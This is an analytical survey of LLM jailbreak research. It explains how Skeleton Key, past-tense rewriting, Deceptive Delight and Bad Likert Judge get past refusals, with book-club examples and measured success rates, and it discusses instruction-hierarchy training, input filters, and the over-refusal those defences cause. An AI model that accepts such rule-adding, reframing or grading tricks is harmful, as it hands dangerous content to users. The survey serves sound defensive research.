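Skeleton Key is a jailbreak in which the user asks a model to add a rule to its guidelines, under which it answers every request and puts a warning before any answer it would otherwise have refused. Microsoft published the technique on 26 June 2024, according to ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs*. Mark Russinovich, one of the Crescendo researchers, had already briefly described it as Master Key in a talk at Microsoft's Build conference. As with many of the prompts that hobbyists shared, the user claims a special status and dictates the form of the answer, but Skeleton Key needs no fictional character or disguised spelling.

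### Adding a rule instead of removing one

The attack takes more than one turn. In the example Microsoft published, the user first asks for something forbidden and the model refuses. The user then describes the setting as research by people trained in safety and ethics, and asks the model to update its behaviour. If the attack works, the model confirms that it has updated its guidelines, and the user can then ask for anything directly.

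A reader could try the same thing on the book-club assistant by telling it everyone in the group has finished the novel. The reader asks it to keep its rules but put a spoiler notice above any answer that gives away the plot. If the assistant agrees, the reader can ask who the murderer is, then who helped, with no further persuasion.

Microsoft did not test why asking a model to add to its rules works. One plausible reason is that the warning lets the model seem careful while still giving the whole answer. Chat models learn to attach cautions to answers about medicine or law, so a caution above a dangerous answer is a familiar pattern. Refusal training has probably also covered blunt demands to ignore the rules better than polite requests to amend them. Running the attack with and without the warning would test the first explanation, but Microsoft published no such comparison.

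Once a model agrees to the rule change that Skeleton Key requests, the user can ask directly for forbidden content on any subject, whereas a Crescendo user has to approach each new subject gradually and indirectly. Skeleton Key is therefore quicker to use but easier to detect, because both the request to change the rules and the later requests for forbidden content are explicit. A filter that reads one message at a time could catch either kind of request, but it would find few signs of an attack in a Crescendo conversation.

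Microsoft says any jailbreak narrows the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. The attacker needs legitimate access to the model and gains no access to other users' data. In a post three weeks before the disclosure, Microsoft (2024) argued that a jailbreak should have no severity rating of its own because the damage depends on the application around the model. Harmful text shown to one user is a limited incident, but the same jailbreak is more serious if the model can take automated actions.

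### What the test of April and May 2024 can support

Microsoft lists seven models on which Skeleton Key worked: Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. The company tried tasks in areas including explosives, biological weapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. Microsoft claims all seven models "complied fully and without censorship", apart from the warning at the top.

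Microsoft published no success rates for Skeleton Key and did not say how many attempts it made or who judged the answers. In an earlier post, it had promised that future articles on new jailbreaks would include "evidential testing results". It also noted in that post that a model can respond differently to the same input, which is why the number of attempts matters.

If Microsoft opened a new conversation for each of the eight areas and the attack worked the first time in all of them, its true success rate is unlikely to be much below 69%, because an attack with that rate would succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time. But Skeleton Key needs the model's agreement only once. If the testers obtained it once and then asked about all eight areas in the same conversation, they had one success, which an attack that works one time in twenty could have produced by luck. If they retried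 until the model agreed, the result sets no useful lower limit on the success rate.

The list also leaves out the models that resisted. Microsoft mentions one, GPT-4, but does not say how many models it tested, so the success rate can't be calculated from the seven successes. It labels Llama 3 and Gemini Pro "base" and the other five "hosted" without defining either term. "Base" usually means a model without instruction training, but it can't mean that here because Llama 3 70B Instruct has had that training. The labels may separate models that Microsoft ran without a provider's filters from those it reached through a provider's service.

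It is also unclear what counted as compliance. *JailMeter* (2026), which proposes an automated way of judging jailbreaks, attributes unreliable success rates mainly to inconsistent criteria and to text that the jailbreak itself adds to the response. It counts a success only when the response both reflects the harmful intent and completely answers the original question. Microsoft's phrase suggests a similarly strict standard, but nobody outside the company can apply it to the answers, and Microsoft does not report checking whether they were correct. The test therefore does not show that Skeleton Key meets the stricter definition of a universal jailbreak that Sharma and colleagues use.

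TechRadar's *AI models could be hacked* describes the only outside check from the time, an informal test in which reporters tried the published example on two chatbots after the announcement. Gemini gave them instructions for an incendiary weapon, while ChatGPT replied that it still had to follow legal and ethical guidelines. ChatGPT may have refused because OpenAI had acted on Microsoft's private warning, because its system message helped, or by chance, in which case a second try would have worked. The article doesn't specify which version of ChatGPT was tested.

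If Microsoft's account is accurate, the weakness affected models from six companies in the spring of 2024 and extended to more than one kind of harmful content. The test results can't be used to rank the seven models, or to compare Skeleton Key with Crescendo or many-shot jailbreaking, which researchers had measured with repeated attempts. But Microsoft added the attack to PyRIT, its free toolkit for testing AI systems, so others could run it on later models and count the results.

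### GPT-4 and the system message

GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key in a user message but not in the system message. Most software built on GPT-4 does not let its users write the system message, but anyone who calls the model through the API can, so the attack was harder to use in finished products than on the model directly.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, its safety document for the model, had already demonstrated an attack through a hostile system message and called it "one of the most effective methods" of breaking GPT-4 at the time. System messages are supposed to change how the model behaves, and GPT-4 could not tell a legitimate operator from an attacker with an API key.

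Microsoft reasonably credits the separation of system messages from user text for resistance to Skeleton Key, but the attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which also receive system messages separately. Separation is evidently not enough, and the model also has to learn that system messages take priority over user text.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI researchers had proposed a method for teaching this in April 2024, the month Microsoft's tests began. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. They proposed that the system message should outrank the user, and the user should outrank third-party text such as web pages. Under their scheme, a model should follow a lower-ranking instruction that is "aligned", meaning that it fits the higher-ranking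 ones. It should ignore a "misaligned" instruction, or refuse when there is no other way to proceed.

The training examples came mostly from other language models, and the two cases needed opposite recipes:

- For aligned instructions, a model splits a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts. The researchers place the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and train the target model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
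- For misaligned instructions, they train the target model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a passage, and the passage turns out to be an order to become a greeting bot. The correct answer lists the verbs in the order.

For attacks hidden in web pages, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to insert instructions that confused the target model. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on all this material and compared it with a copy fine-tuned similarly but without the hierarchy examples.

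Robustness improved on every main test, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on types of attack deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks. Scores on general ability stayed comparable. Explaining the hierarchy in the system message worked far less well than training, although combining the two sometimes worked best.

The jailbreak result is hard to interpret because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, the most trusted position. Learning to rank instructions would therefore not explain why the model resisted them. The training may instead have made the model more likely to resist any text that resembles an attack. The over-refusal tests also suggest this, since the trained model did worse than the baseline on two sets of harmless requests, one of which was wrapped in jailbreak prompts. Wallace and colleagues expected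 more data to fix the over-refusals, which they thought would have little effect on ordinary use.

Skeleton Key is also difficult for the hierarchy to handle because a request to add a rule can be legitimate. In one of the paper's training examples, a user asks a budgeting assistant to remind them regularly to check their real bank statements, and the correct response is to agree. In another, a user tells a hobby assistant to answer every request with the same absurd suggestion and push an expensive purchase, and the correct response is to refuse. Since both users are adding a standing rule, the model has to judge what the rule would do. Skeleton Key makes this harder by presenting a rule that cancels the others as one that supplements them.

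Hierarchy training can't explain GPT-4's resistance, because OpenAI said in July that GPT-4o mini was the first model in its API to use the method (Willison, 2024). Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested that model and found that system instructions were "still not a security boundary". Wallace and colleagues had warned that their own models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

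A model that ranks instructions well does not necessarily resist jailbreaks well either. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) published its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. They did best of all the models tested at obeying the system message when a user's request conflicted with it, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3, but did less well than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. OpenAI had found the conflicting prompts by attacking its own models and reused them unchanged on Claude, which may have raised Claude's scores on the first test. Still, a jailbreak often conflicts with no written instruction, and when the system message is empty, the model has only its training to rely on.

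OpenAI was still working on the method in 2026, when its paper *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* described how earlier training could go wrong. A model may fail because the instructions are complicated, not because it misjudged their rank. A language model acting as judge can reward the wrong answer, and the trained model can earn high rewards by refusing everything. OpenAI's new training tasks use simple instructions, such as answering only yes or no, and a short program checks whether the model followed them. The table compares GPT-5 Mini before and after this training on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

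| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System message against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Harmless requests not refused (TensorTrust) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The third row is closest to the GPT-4 exception. In its Model Spec of May 2024, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) had set up a separate role for its own messages and renamed the operator's role from "system" to "developer". OpenAI's own instructions now rank first, so a customer who put Skeleton Key in the operator's message would, in principle, be asking for something that higher-ranking instructions forbid. The new training made no difference on conflicts between those two levels, though the test covers such conflicts in general, not Skeleton Key in particular. The fall in the preference score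 suggests that the model performed slightly worse in ordinary use, although OpenAI reports no general loss of ability.

### Blocking the request and changing the model

Microsoft responded to Skeleton Key mainly by filtering inputs, without changing the models themselves. It used a filter called Prompt Shields to detect and block the attack on the models it manages on Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft had announced Prompt Shields in preview that March, before the tests began, and made it generally available on 3 September (Shao 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*). It did not disclose whether the filter already caught Skeleton Key or needed further training to do so.

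Microsoft's current documentation lists four classes of user attack that the filter recognises: attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversations inside a single message, role play, and encoded text. Skeleton Key belongs to the first class, and many-shot jailbreaking resembles the second. Crescendo, which uses ordinary-looking questions, fits none of them.

Prompt Shields is on by default for models that Azure hosts as a service, and Microsoft recommended the strictest threshold. A customer can set it to block attacks or only to "annotate" them, which records the detection but lets the prompt through. Microsoft's documentation suggests annotating to deal with false alarms, so a customer whose harmless users keep triggering the filter may end up recording attacks without blocking them. Microsoft gave no figures for false alarms or for how many reworded versions of Skeleton Key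 the filter would catch.

The company also updated its Copilot assistants, describing the changes as updates to the "LLM technology" behind its products. That could mean new training, a new system message or another filter, so outsiders can't tell whether any model changed.

For customers building their own products, Microsoft recommended several layers:

- **Input filter.** This acts on the request to change the rules, and also on the open requests that follow it.
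- **System message.** The operator tells the model to prevent attempts to undermine its safety instructions. The evidence for this layer is weak. *IHEval* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, stated the order of priority in the prompt and found no noticeable improvement. OpenAI's 2026 results suggest that safety rules in the system message work better once a model has had hierarchy training, so the value of this layer depends on what the developer has already done.
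- **Output filter.** This still works after the model has accepted the new rule, because the warning on top doesn't disguise the text below it.
- **Abuse monitoring.** This suits Skeleton Key better than Crescendo, since the user of an unlocked model leaves a record of explicit requests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes similar monitoring, with penalties from a warning to a ban.

None of these layers changes how the model itself responds to a request to amend its rules. A Llama 3 model behind Azure's filter is as likely to accept Skeleton Key as a copy on someone's own server, but only the first has Prompt Shields in front of it. Microsoft had acknowledged this limit in early June, when it reported that it had dealt with its example of Crescendo in its safety filters but that the models were still susceptible.

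### The other developers

Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere appear to have made no public statement about Skeleton Key, and neither ITPro nor TechRadar quotes one. It is therefore unknown whether any of them retrained a model or added a filter because of Microsoft's advance warning.

Companies often stay silent like this even when a public body asks for a statement. For its vulnerability note on two other jailbreaks, CERT/CC (2025) notified Anthropic, Google and Mistral on 6 March and Meta on 18 March, but none of the four had sent a statement by 25 April. A company that says nothing may still have acted, as OpenAI seems to have done in November 2023, when GPT-3.5 began refusing well-known jailbreak prompts without any announcement.

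## Rewriting a request in the past tense

In past-tense rewriting, the user turns a forbidden request into a question about how people used to do the thing. Unlike Skeleton Key, this involves no argument with the model about its rules. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that it was often enough to get past the refusals of leading models. They wanted to find a gap in refusal training rather than build the strongest possible attack, so they left out known additions such as dictating the opening words of the reply. They later presented the work at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, in a version that also covers OpenAI's first reasoning models.

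### Why the question gets through

The book-club assistant refuses to tell a reader who the murderer is, but a full answer to how the novel's first reviewers worked it out has to name the murderer. Similarly, a full account of how people did something ten years ago can serve as instructions today, because the method usually still works.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that the refusal examples don't cover past-tense requests, the kind of gap that Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization. These requests also look like ordinary history questions, which the model has learned to answer.

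Refusals carry over from English to other languages, even without refusal examples in those languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently, because tense changes the meaning. They did not examine any model's internal representations to check this.

### The test and its results

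The researchers took 100 harmful requests in ten categories from JailbreakBench, a public test set. GPT-3.5 Turbo, guided by three examples, rewrote each request as a past-tense question up to 20 times, and the target model answered each version. The ASR is the share of requests that got at least one unsafe answer. GPT-4 was the main judge and rated answers from 1 to 10. Llama 3 70B and a simple rule-based check also judged the answers.

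| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, Llama 3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Phi-3-Mini (Microsoft) | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |
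| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% | 50% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% | 50% |

Allowing 20 tries explains only part of the increase. On GPT-4o, a single rewording succeeded on 57% of the requests. If every request were equally hard, 20 tries would have succeeded on practically all of them, not 88%. In a test of 50 AdvBench requests with up to 100 tries each, the researchers succeeded on all 50. The Decoder's *Researchers uncover an all too easy trick to bypass LLM safeguards* also reports reproducing the effect on GPT-4o.

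Measured success rates depended heavily on the judge. The Llama 3 judge, which required specific harmful details, gave lower past-tense success rates than the GPT-4 judge on every model. The rule-based check was the least reliable, since it counted 34% of direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successes, while the GPT-4 judge counted 1%. But success rates were much higher for past-tense requests than for direct ones under all three judges.

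Llama 3 8B resisted best, perhaps partly because the researchers gave it a long safety-focused system message, while most of the others had short default ones. R2D2 did worst, even though its developers had trained it against GCG, an automated attack that appends optimized strings of characters to a request. GPT-4o was also more vulnerable to past-tense rewriting than to GCG. Under the Llama 3 judge, GCG strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% to GPT-4o, but past-tense rewriting worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

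The attack had a nearly perfect success rate against most models on hacking, fraud and economic harm, but was less effective on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers suggest that requests in the second group contain words that trigger a refusal in any tense. The attack also struggled with very specific tasks, such as writing a poem glorifying a particular event. Rewriting turns a request to produce something into a question about how people produced it, so it works better for getting general know-how than for getting a specific piece of text.

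Crescendo sometimes used the past tense too. The final question in one published conversation is how something was made "back then", and Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this question is often enough without the earlier turns.

### Past and future

Future-tense questions usually worked less well than past-tense ones, but on most models they still worked much better than direct requests. The gap between the two tenses was proportionally largest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the future tense worked on 5% of the requests and the past tense on 53%. The exception was R2D2, where the future tense was slightly more effective according to both the Llama 3 judge and the rule-based check. The paper's appendix repeats the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, apparently by mistake, so the exact wording of the future-tense instructions is uncertain.

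Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations. The harmful requests in refusal training data may more often be about future or hypothetical events than past ones, or models may treat questions about the past as historical and questions about the future as plans. Testing the first explanation would require the training data, which most developers do not publish.

OpenAI had trained its reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, to consider its usage policies in a chain of thought before answering. Summaries of the reasoning behind successful attacks showed that the model had noticed the request might be harmful, but often answered anyway because the question was historical. The answers tended to be less useful to an attacker. For example, the model might explain in general terms how to write an article without writing it. OpenAI also ran a separate input filter in front of both models,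 which blocked 78% of direct requests on average but only 27% of past-tense ones.

### Training the gap away

To see whether further training could fix the problem, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. They rewrote 50 of the harmful requests as 394 past-tense questions, paired each question with the same refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They also mixed in ordinary conversations to limit over-refusal, and changed only the number of these conversations between runs. The conversation counts below are calculated from the shares.

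| Refusals as share of training data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack failed on all the test requests, but the model also refused 22 of 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics. At 2%, it refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still worked on 12 of the 50 test requests. The researchers compare the 2% result favourably with Llama 3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests and had a past-tense attack success rate of 27%. They think more data would improve the trade-off. The number of refusals in the training data never changed, so over-refusal rose because there were fewer ordinary conversations to balance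 them.

The test left out the harmless questions most likely to be wrongly refused. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mood Matters* that all the requests in the test set are commands, including the 100 harmless ones. A model that had learned to refuse dangerous-sounding questions about the past might also refuse a student who asks how a historical poisoning was done, and this test would not detect it.

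The training and test questions also came from the same rewriting method, so the 0% result shows that the fix extends to new harmful topics, but not that it holds against other forms of question.

### Tense or question form?

The 2024 experiment changed the sentence type as well as the tense, because most of the direct requests were commands and the rewritten ones were questions. To separate the effects, Klerings and colleagues had a model rewrite the same 100 harmful requests in seven other grammatical forms. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, none of the commands succeeded. Present-tense questions succeeded 11 times, future-tense questions 12 times and past-tense questions 17 times. Most of the increase on this model came from phrasing the request as a question, and the past tense added to it.

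Conditional phrasing, which makes the request hypothetical, worked even better, with 24 successes. It was the most effective form on all 16 open models in the main test, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. With ten tries per request, it raised the attack success rate 15 to 71 percentage points above that of commands. Larger models were not consistently safer.

To look for the cause inside the models, Klerings and colleagues then trained a simple classifier only on the internal states that commands produced. It could tell harmful from harmless requests about equally well in every form, although its accuracy was only around 70%. This suggests that models still detect the harm when the grammar changes but do not always act on it. In Gemma 2 2B, they found an internal feature that responds to commands. Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful request in another form that it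 had previously answered, while amplifying random features had the same effect only 18% of the time. It also made the model refuse roughly half of the harmless requests on sensitive topics that it had answered before, so refusal seems to depend on both apparent harm and command-like phrasing.

Training data is a likely source of this habit. In three public datasets used to train chat models, commands made up 59% to 87% of the prompts the researchers classified, depending on the dataset and the training stage. To test the connection, they trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. When they included safety examples, these made up 1% of the data. The table gives the attack success rate per request with ten tries.

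| Form of request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Training on varied examples protected the model against all the indirect forms in the table and barely changed its scores on general ability, but the ASR for plain commands rose from 0% to 23%. The researchers suggest that this happened because the varied set contained fewer safety examples phrased as commands, while the rest of the training data still trained the model to obey commands. A larger training set might prevent this increase, since they used only a tenth of the original data. They present the experiment as evidence of what causes the vulnerability, not as a complete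 fix.

### Do later models refuse?

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the flagship models of late 2025. Said and Sani wrote 60 harmful requests based on threats in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and election interference. They put each request into four time frames in both English and Hausa, a West African language. Each model answered each version once, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. These are the shares of unsafe answers in English.

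| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |

All three models gave more unsafe answers to requests in the past tense than in the present, and fewer to requests in the future tense. The same order held in Hausa. The present-tense versions were also questions, so question form can't explain the difference.

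The high absolute rates are harder to interpret. Across both languages, the models gave unsafe answers to 60% of present-tense questions, so the set included many requests they would have answered anyway, perhaps ones about cheating in exams or evading tax. The judge may also have counted some answers as unsafe that only described what people once did. Two human experts checked 270 answers and agreed with the judge on 87%, and in most of the disagreements the judge had missed an unsafe answer. These results can't be compared directly with the 88% on GPT-4o, which was measured with different requests, 20 tries and a different judge. They are still good evidence that models were more likely to give unsafe answers to past-tense questions more than a year after this effect was published.

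Studies of other kinds of model have had similar results. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training small reasoning models to refuse plainly worded harmful requests made them considerably more resistant to past-tense rewriting, but the attack still often worked. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found that past-tense requests also outperformed future-tense ones on three image generators, though the preprint's success rates are not consistent with one another.

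### Why a narrow trick is easier to remove

Past-tense rewriting is easy to train against because it is easy to describe. A developer can apply the attacker's rewriting method to a list of harmful requests and collect hundreds of training examples with little effort. The training doesn't have to remove a useful skill, since nobody needs a model to give harmful answers to past-tense requests. Its main drawback is over-refusal, which developers can reduce by including ordinary conversations in the training data.

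Users need models to learn from examples in the prompt, and this ability works for any pattern and any number of examples. A developer has to make the model ignore one kind of example while still learning from the others. Anthropic tried to do this with fine-tuning, but it failed against longer prompts.

The fixed personas that hobbyists shared are another narrow target for safety training. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested three well-known personas, including DAN, on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with five tries per request. The personas succeeded on at most 1% of requests. Without a jailbreak, 7% of the same requests succeeded on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han attribute this to safety training against fixed personas. But disguising the request as a code-completion task, with up to 36 tries, worked on 97% of requests to GPT-4o and 24% to Claude Sonnet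 4.

Broader training against surface disguises has had mixed results. Klerings and colleagues tested a method that trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. On Gemma 2 9B, it only reduced the gap between commands and the worst grammatical form from 25 to 19 percentage points. A developer can add past-tense refusals in one round of fine-tuning, but they have to find the other forms before training against them.

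## Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge

Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge are multi-turn jailbreaks that place a forbidden request inside an ordinary-looking task, which is telling a story in the first and grading texts in the second. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published Deceptive Delight in October 2024 and Bad Likert Judge at the end of that December. Unit 42 reported success rates but didn't identify the models.

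### One forbidden topic among harmless ones

A reader could ask the book-club assistant for a short story that connects a graduation, a wedding and the night of the murder in the novel. The assistant writes a few vague sentences about each. The reader then asks it to expand on all three, and to describe the night of the murder more fully, the assistant has to reveal who was there. If that description is still thin, the reader asks for more about that night alone.

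Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight* describes an attack that takes two or three turns. The attacker picks a forbidden topic and two harmless ones, then asks for a narrative that links them. In the second turn, the attacker asks for more detail on each topic, and the forbidden content often appears in the answer. An optional third turn covers only the forbidden topic. Because the steps are the same for any topic, the attacker can write all the messages in advance, whereas a Crescendo attacker has to read each answer before asking the next question.

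The researchers attribute the success to a limited "attention span", meaning that a model reading harmless and dangerous material together concentrates on the harmless part and overlooks the rest. The comparison with human attention is loose, because three topics in one short message are unlikely to strain a model that can process thousands of tokens. The only experiment in the post that bears on the explanation varied the number of harmless topics. The attack succeeded 63.7% of the time with one, 68.6% with two and 60.5% with three. If distraction were the main cause, a third harmless topic should have helped. Instead the answers became less detailed about the forbidden topic, so fewer of them passed the judge, although the researchers say the differences are not significant.

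The order of the requests may matter more. In the Crescendo tests on LLaMA-2, a final request that used the forbidden word nearly always failed, while one that replaced it with "it" succeeded. Deceptive Delight names its forbidden topic at the start but only asks the model to mention it in a story. It asks for detail later, by referring to events in the story the model has already written.

The fictional setting probably helps too. *JailbreakLens* (2024) probed Llama-2-7b's internal states to see whether the model registered various jailbreak prompts as harmful. Prompts from DeepInception, an earlier attack that uses nested fictional scenes, registered as safe at every layer, while prompts from less deceptive attacks such as PAIR gradually registered as harmful in the deeper layers. The study did not cover Deceptive Delight, so this is evidence about fiction in general.

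### Eight thousand attempts on eight models

Unit 42 tested Deceptive Delight on 40 forbidden topics in six categories, including violence, self-harm and hate. For each topic, the team wrote five versions of the attack, varying the harmless topics or the number of them. It ran each version five times on each of eight models, for 1,000 attempts per model. The attack succeeded in 64.6% of the 8,000 attempts, compared with 5.8% when the team put the forbidden topics to the models directly. The repeats make the average more stable, but it still depends on 40 topics that the researchers chose themselves.

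The team switched off all content filters, so the result measures the models' own refusals, not a product with its usual protections. The attack also tended to succeed more often on models that answered more of the direct requests. Success rates were usually highest for violent topics and much lower for sexual content and hate.

Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for both harmfulness and quality (how relevant and detailed it was). An attempt counted as a success if both scores were at least 3. This test is stricter than checking for a refusal, since an answer that only mentions the topic fails on quality. Success rates were markedly lower on all the models when the team required a 5 on both scales, so the 65% includes many answers of middling detail.

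The post relies on other people's research for evidence of the judge's accuracy, including a study whose judge agreed with human labels 90.7% of the time. That figure may not apply to the post's judge, because accuracy depends on the scoring instructions as well as the model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that evaluation methods using the same judge model differed substantially in how well they agreed with people.

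Harmfulness scores rose by 21% and quality scores by 33% from the second turn to the third. A fourth turn added nothing on average, and both scores slipped on some models. The researchers believe that by then the conversation contains so much unsafe text that sending it back to the model triggers the refusals the attack had avoided.

This explanation conflicts with findings from similar attacks. In Crescendo, the model became more likely to comply as it produced more text, and in many-shot attacks even openly harmful examples made compliance more likely. The model may instead have had little left to add after three turns. The number of refusals in the fourth turn would help settle this, but the post does not report it.

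### Asking a grader for examples

Surveys use Likert scales to measure how strongly people agree with a statement. Many jailbreak studies use language models as judges to grade answers on such a scale. Bad Likert Judge gives the target model the same job, then asks it to write example answers for the grades.

The reader would ask the book-club assistant to help grade reviews of the novel. A review that reveals nothing gets a 1, and one that explains the whole ending gets a 2. Once the assistant agrees, the reader asks for a sample review of each grade, and the sample graded 2 has to name the murderer. Unit 42's *Bad Likert Judge* often adds one or two messages asking the model to extend the highest-scoring example, a short form of Crescendo's escalation.

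The researchers reason that a model able to grade harmful content must have learned what it looks like, and that an indirect question can draw this knowledge out. But every jailbreak depends on the model having such knowledge, so this doesn't explain why the model stops refusing. The grading task probably gives it a respectable reason to write the text, much as the claim of safety research does in Skeleton Key. The request for a harmless sample alongside the harmful one also resembles hobbyist prompts that asked for two replies to each question, one of which could be a refusal. The researchers did not test the attack without the grading task, so their results don't show how much the task contributes.

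Developers can't solve Bad Likert Judge by training models to refuse to grade harmful material, because they use models for that work themselves. Anthropic, for example, had Claude 2.0 judge the answers in its many-shot tests. A narrower rule would let models grade the material they receive but not write new examples that would earn the worst grade. This would preserve most of the useful work, but it would inconvenience people who need test data for safety filters.

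### What "more than 60%" means

Unit 42 built a set of 1,440 cases in eight categories and tested six models. Seven of the categories cover harmful content such as hate, weapons and malware, and the eighth covers leakage of the system message. A language model again served as the judge, grading answers from 1 to 3. On a benchmark labelled by people, it was right 85% of the time, and about 15% of the answers it marked as jailbreaks were not. Its errors may inflate the attack's score more than the baseline's, because plain refusals are easier to judge than partial answers.

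The post's summary gives the rise in the success rate as "more than 60%", but its results section gives it as "over 75 percentage points". These cannot both be percentage-point increases. The table below uses the post's figures for each model. It leaves out system-message leakage and weights the other seven categories equally, which matches the overall rates in Unit 42's charts.

| Model | Direct requests | Bad Likert Judge |
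|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 78% |
| 2 | 1% | 82% |
| 3 | 4% | 83% |
| 4 | 3% | 85% |
| 5 | 6% | 37% |
| 6 | 59% | 88% |
| Average | 12% | 75% |

The average success rate rose by about 63 points, so "more than 60%" means percentage points. A 60% relative increase from 12% would have reached only 19%, whereas the rate became about six times as high. The "over 75" figure matches the rate the attack reached, not the increase. SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak uses models’ evaluation skills against them* gives a slightly lower average of 71.6% for the attack, which would still make the rise about 60 points.

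The average also obscures two unusual models. Model 6 answered most direct requests, so the attack had little room to raise its compliance rate. Model 5 was the most resistant, with attack success rates above 75% for hate and harassment but generally below 40% for other subjects. The remaining four models went from refusing almost every request to complying with about four in five.

The attack made Model 1 reveal its system message in every attempt, but the other models produced only generic statements. A model can invent an example of hate speech from its general knowledge, but it can't give an example of a system-message leak without copying the actual text.

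### What filters did

The team also ran the main Bad Likert Judge test without filters, then repeated the attack with every available prompt and response filter on at the strongest settings. The team reports that the filters cut the success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points, which is impossible because the unfiltered rate was about 75% and no model exceeded 88%. SC Media reports a cut of 89.2% instead, which is possible and would leave a success rate of about 8%.

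Those settings can also block harmless prompts, which the test did not measure because it included none. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* measured this in early 2025 on three unnamed cloud platforms, all running the same language model with every filter at its strictest setting. The researchers used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 published jailbreak prompts that had worked before.

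| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked by input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by input filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

Platform 3 blocked two more attacks than Platform 2 and 125 more harmless prompts, 95 of them mathematics questions. On every platform, most of the attacks that got past the input filter used role play. All 123 attacks were single messages, so the comparison doesn't show how the filters would handle a story or a grading task spread over several turns.

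With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the 123 attacks. The output filters on the three platforms then caught nine, 13 and eight of the remaining 14. The filters added protection, but refusal training that already covered these prompts did most of the blocking. Against Bad Likert Judge, the unfiltered models complied about three times in four, so most of the blocking had to come from the filters.

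Unit 42 did not report any test of Deceptive Delight with content filters on. Its October post recommends such filters but warns that the harmless topics in the prompt are likely to mislead them. The post gives no measurements for its other advice, such as stating the limits of the assistant's role and repeating safety reminders before and after the user's text. Anthropic had found similar reminders effective against many-shot prompts, but they worked only partly against Crescendo.

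### Older tricks on live products

Another Unit 42 study, *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, compared Bad Likert Judge with other attacks under more realistic conditions. The team tested 17 chat products with whatever protections their operators had installed. They worked by hand through the products' websites, up to 10 November 2024, and read the answers themselves. Each strategy had five prompts, which the team replayed five times.

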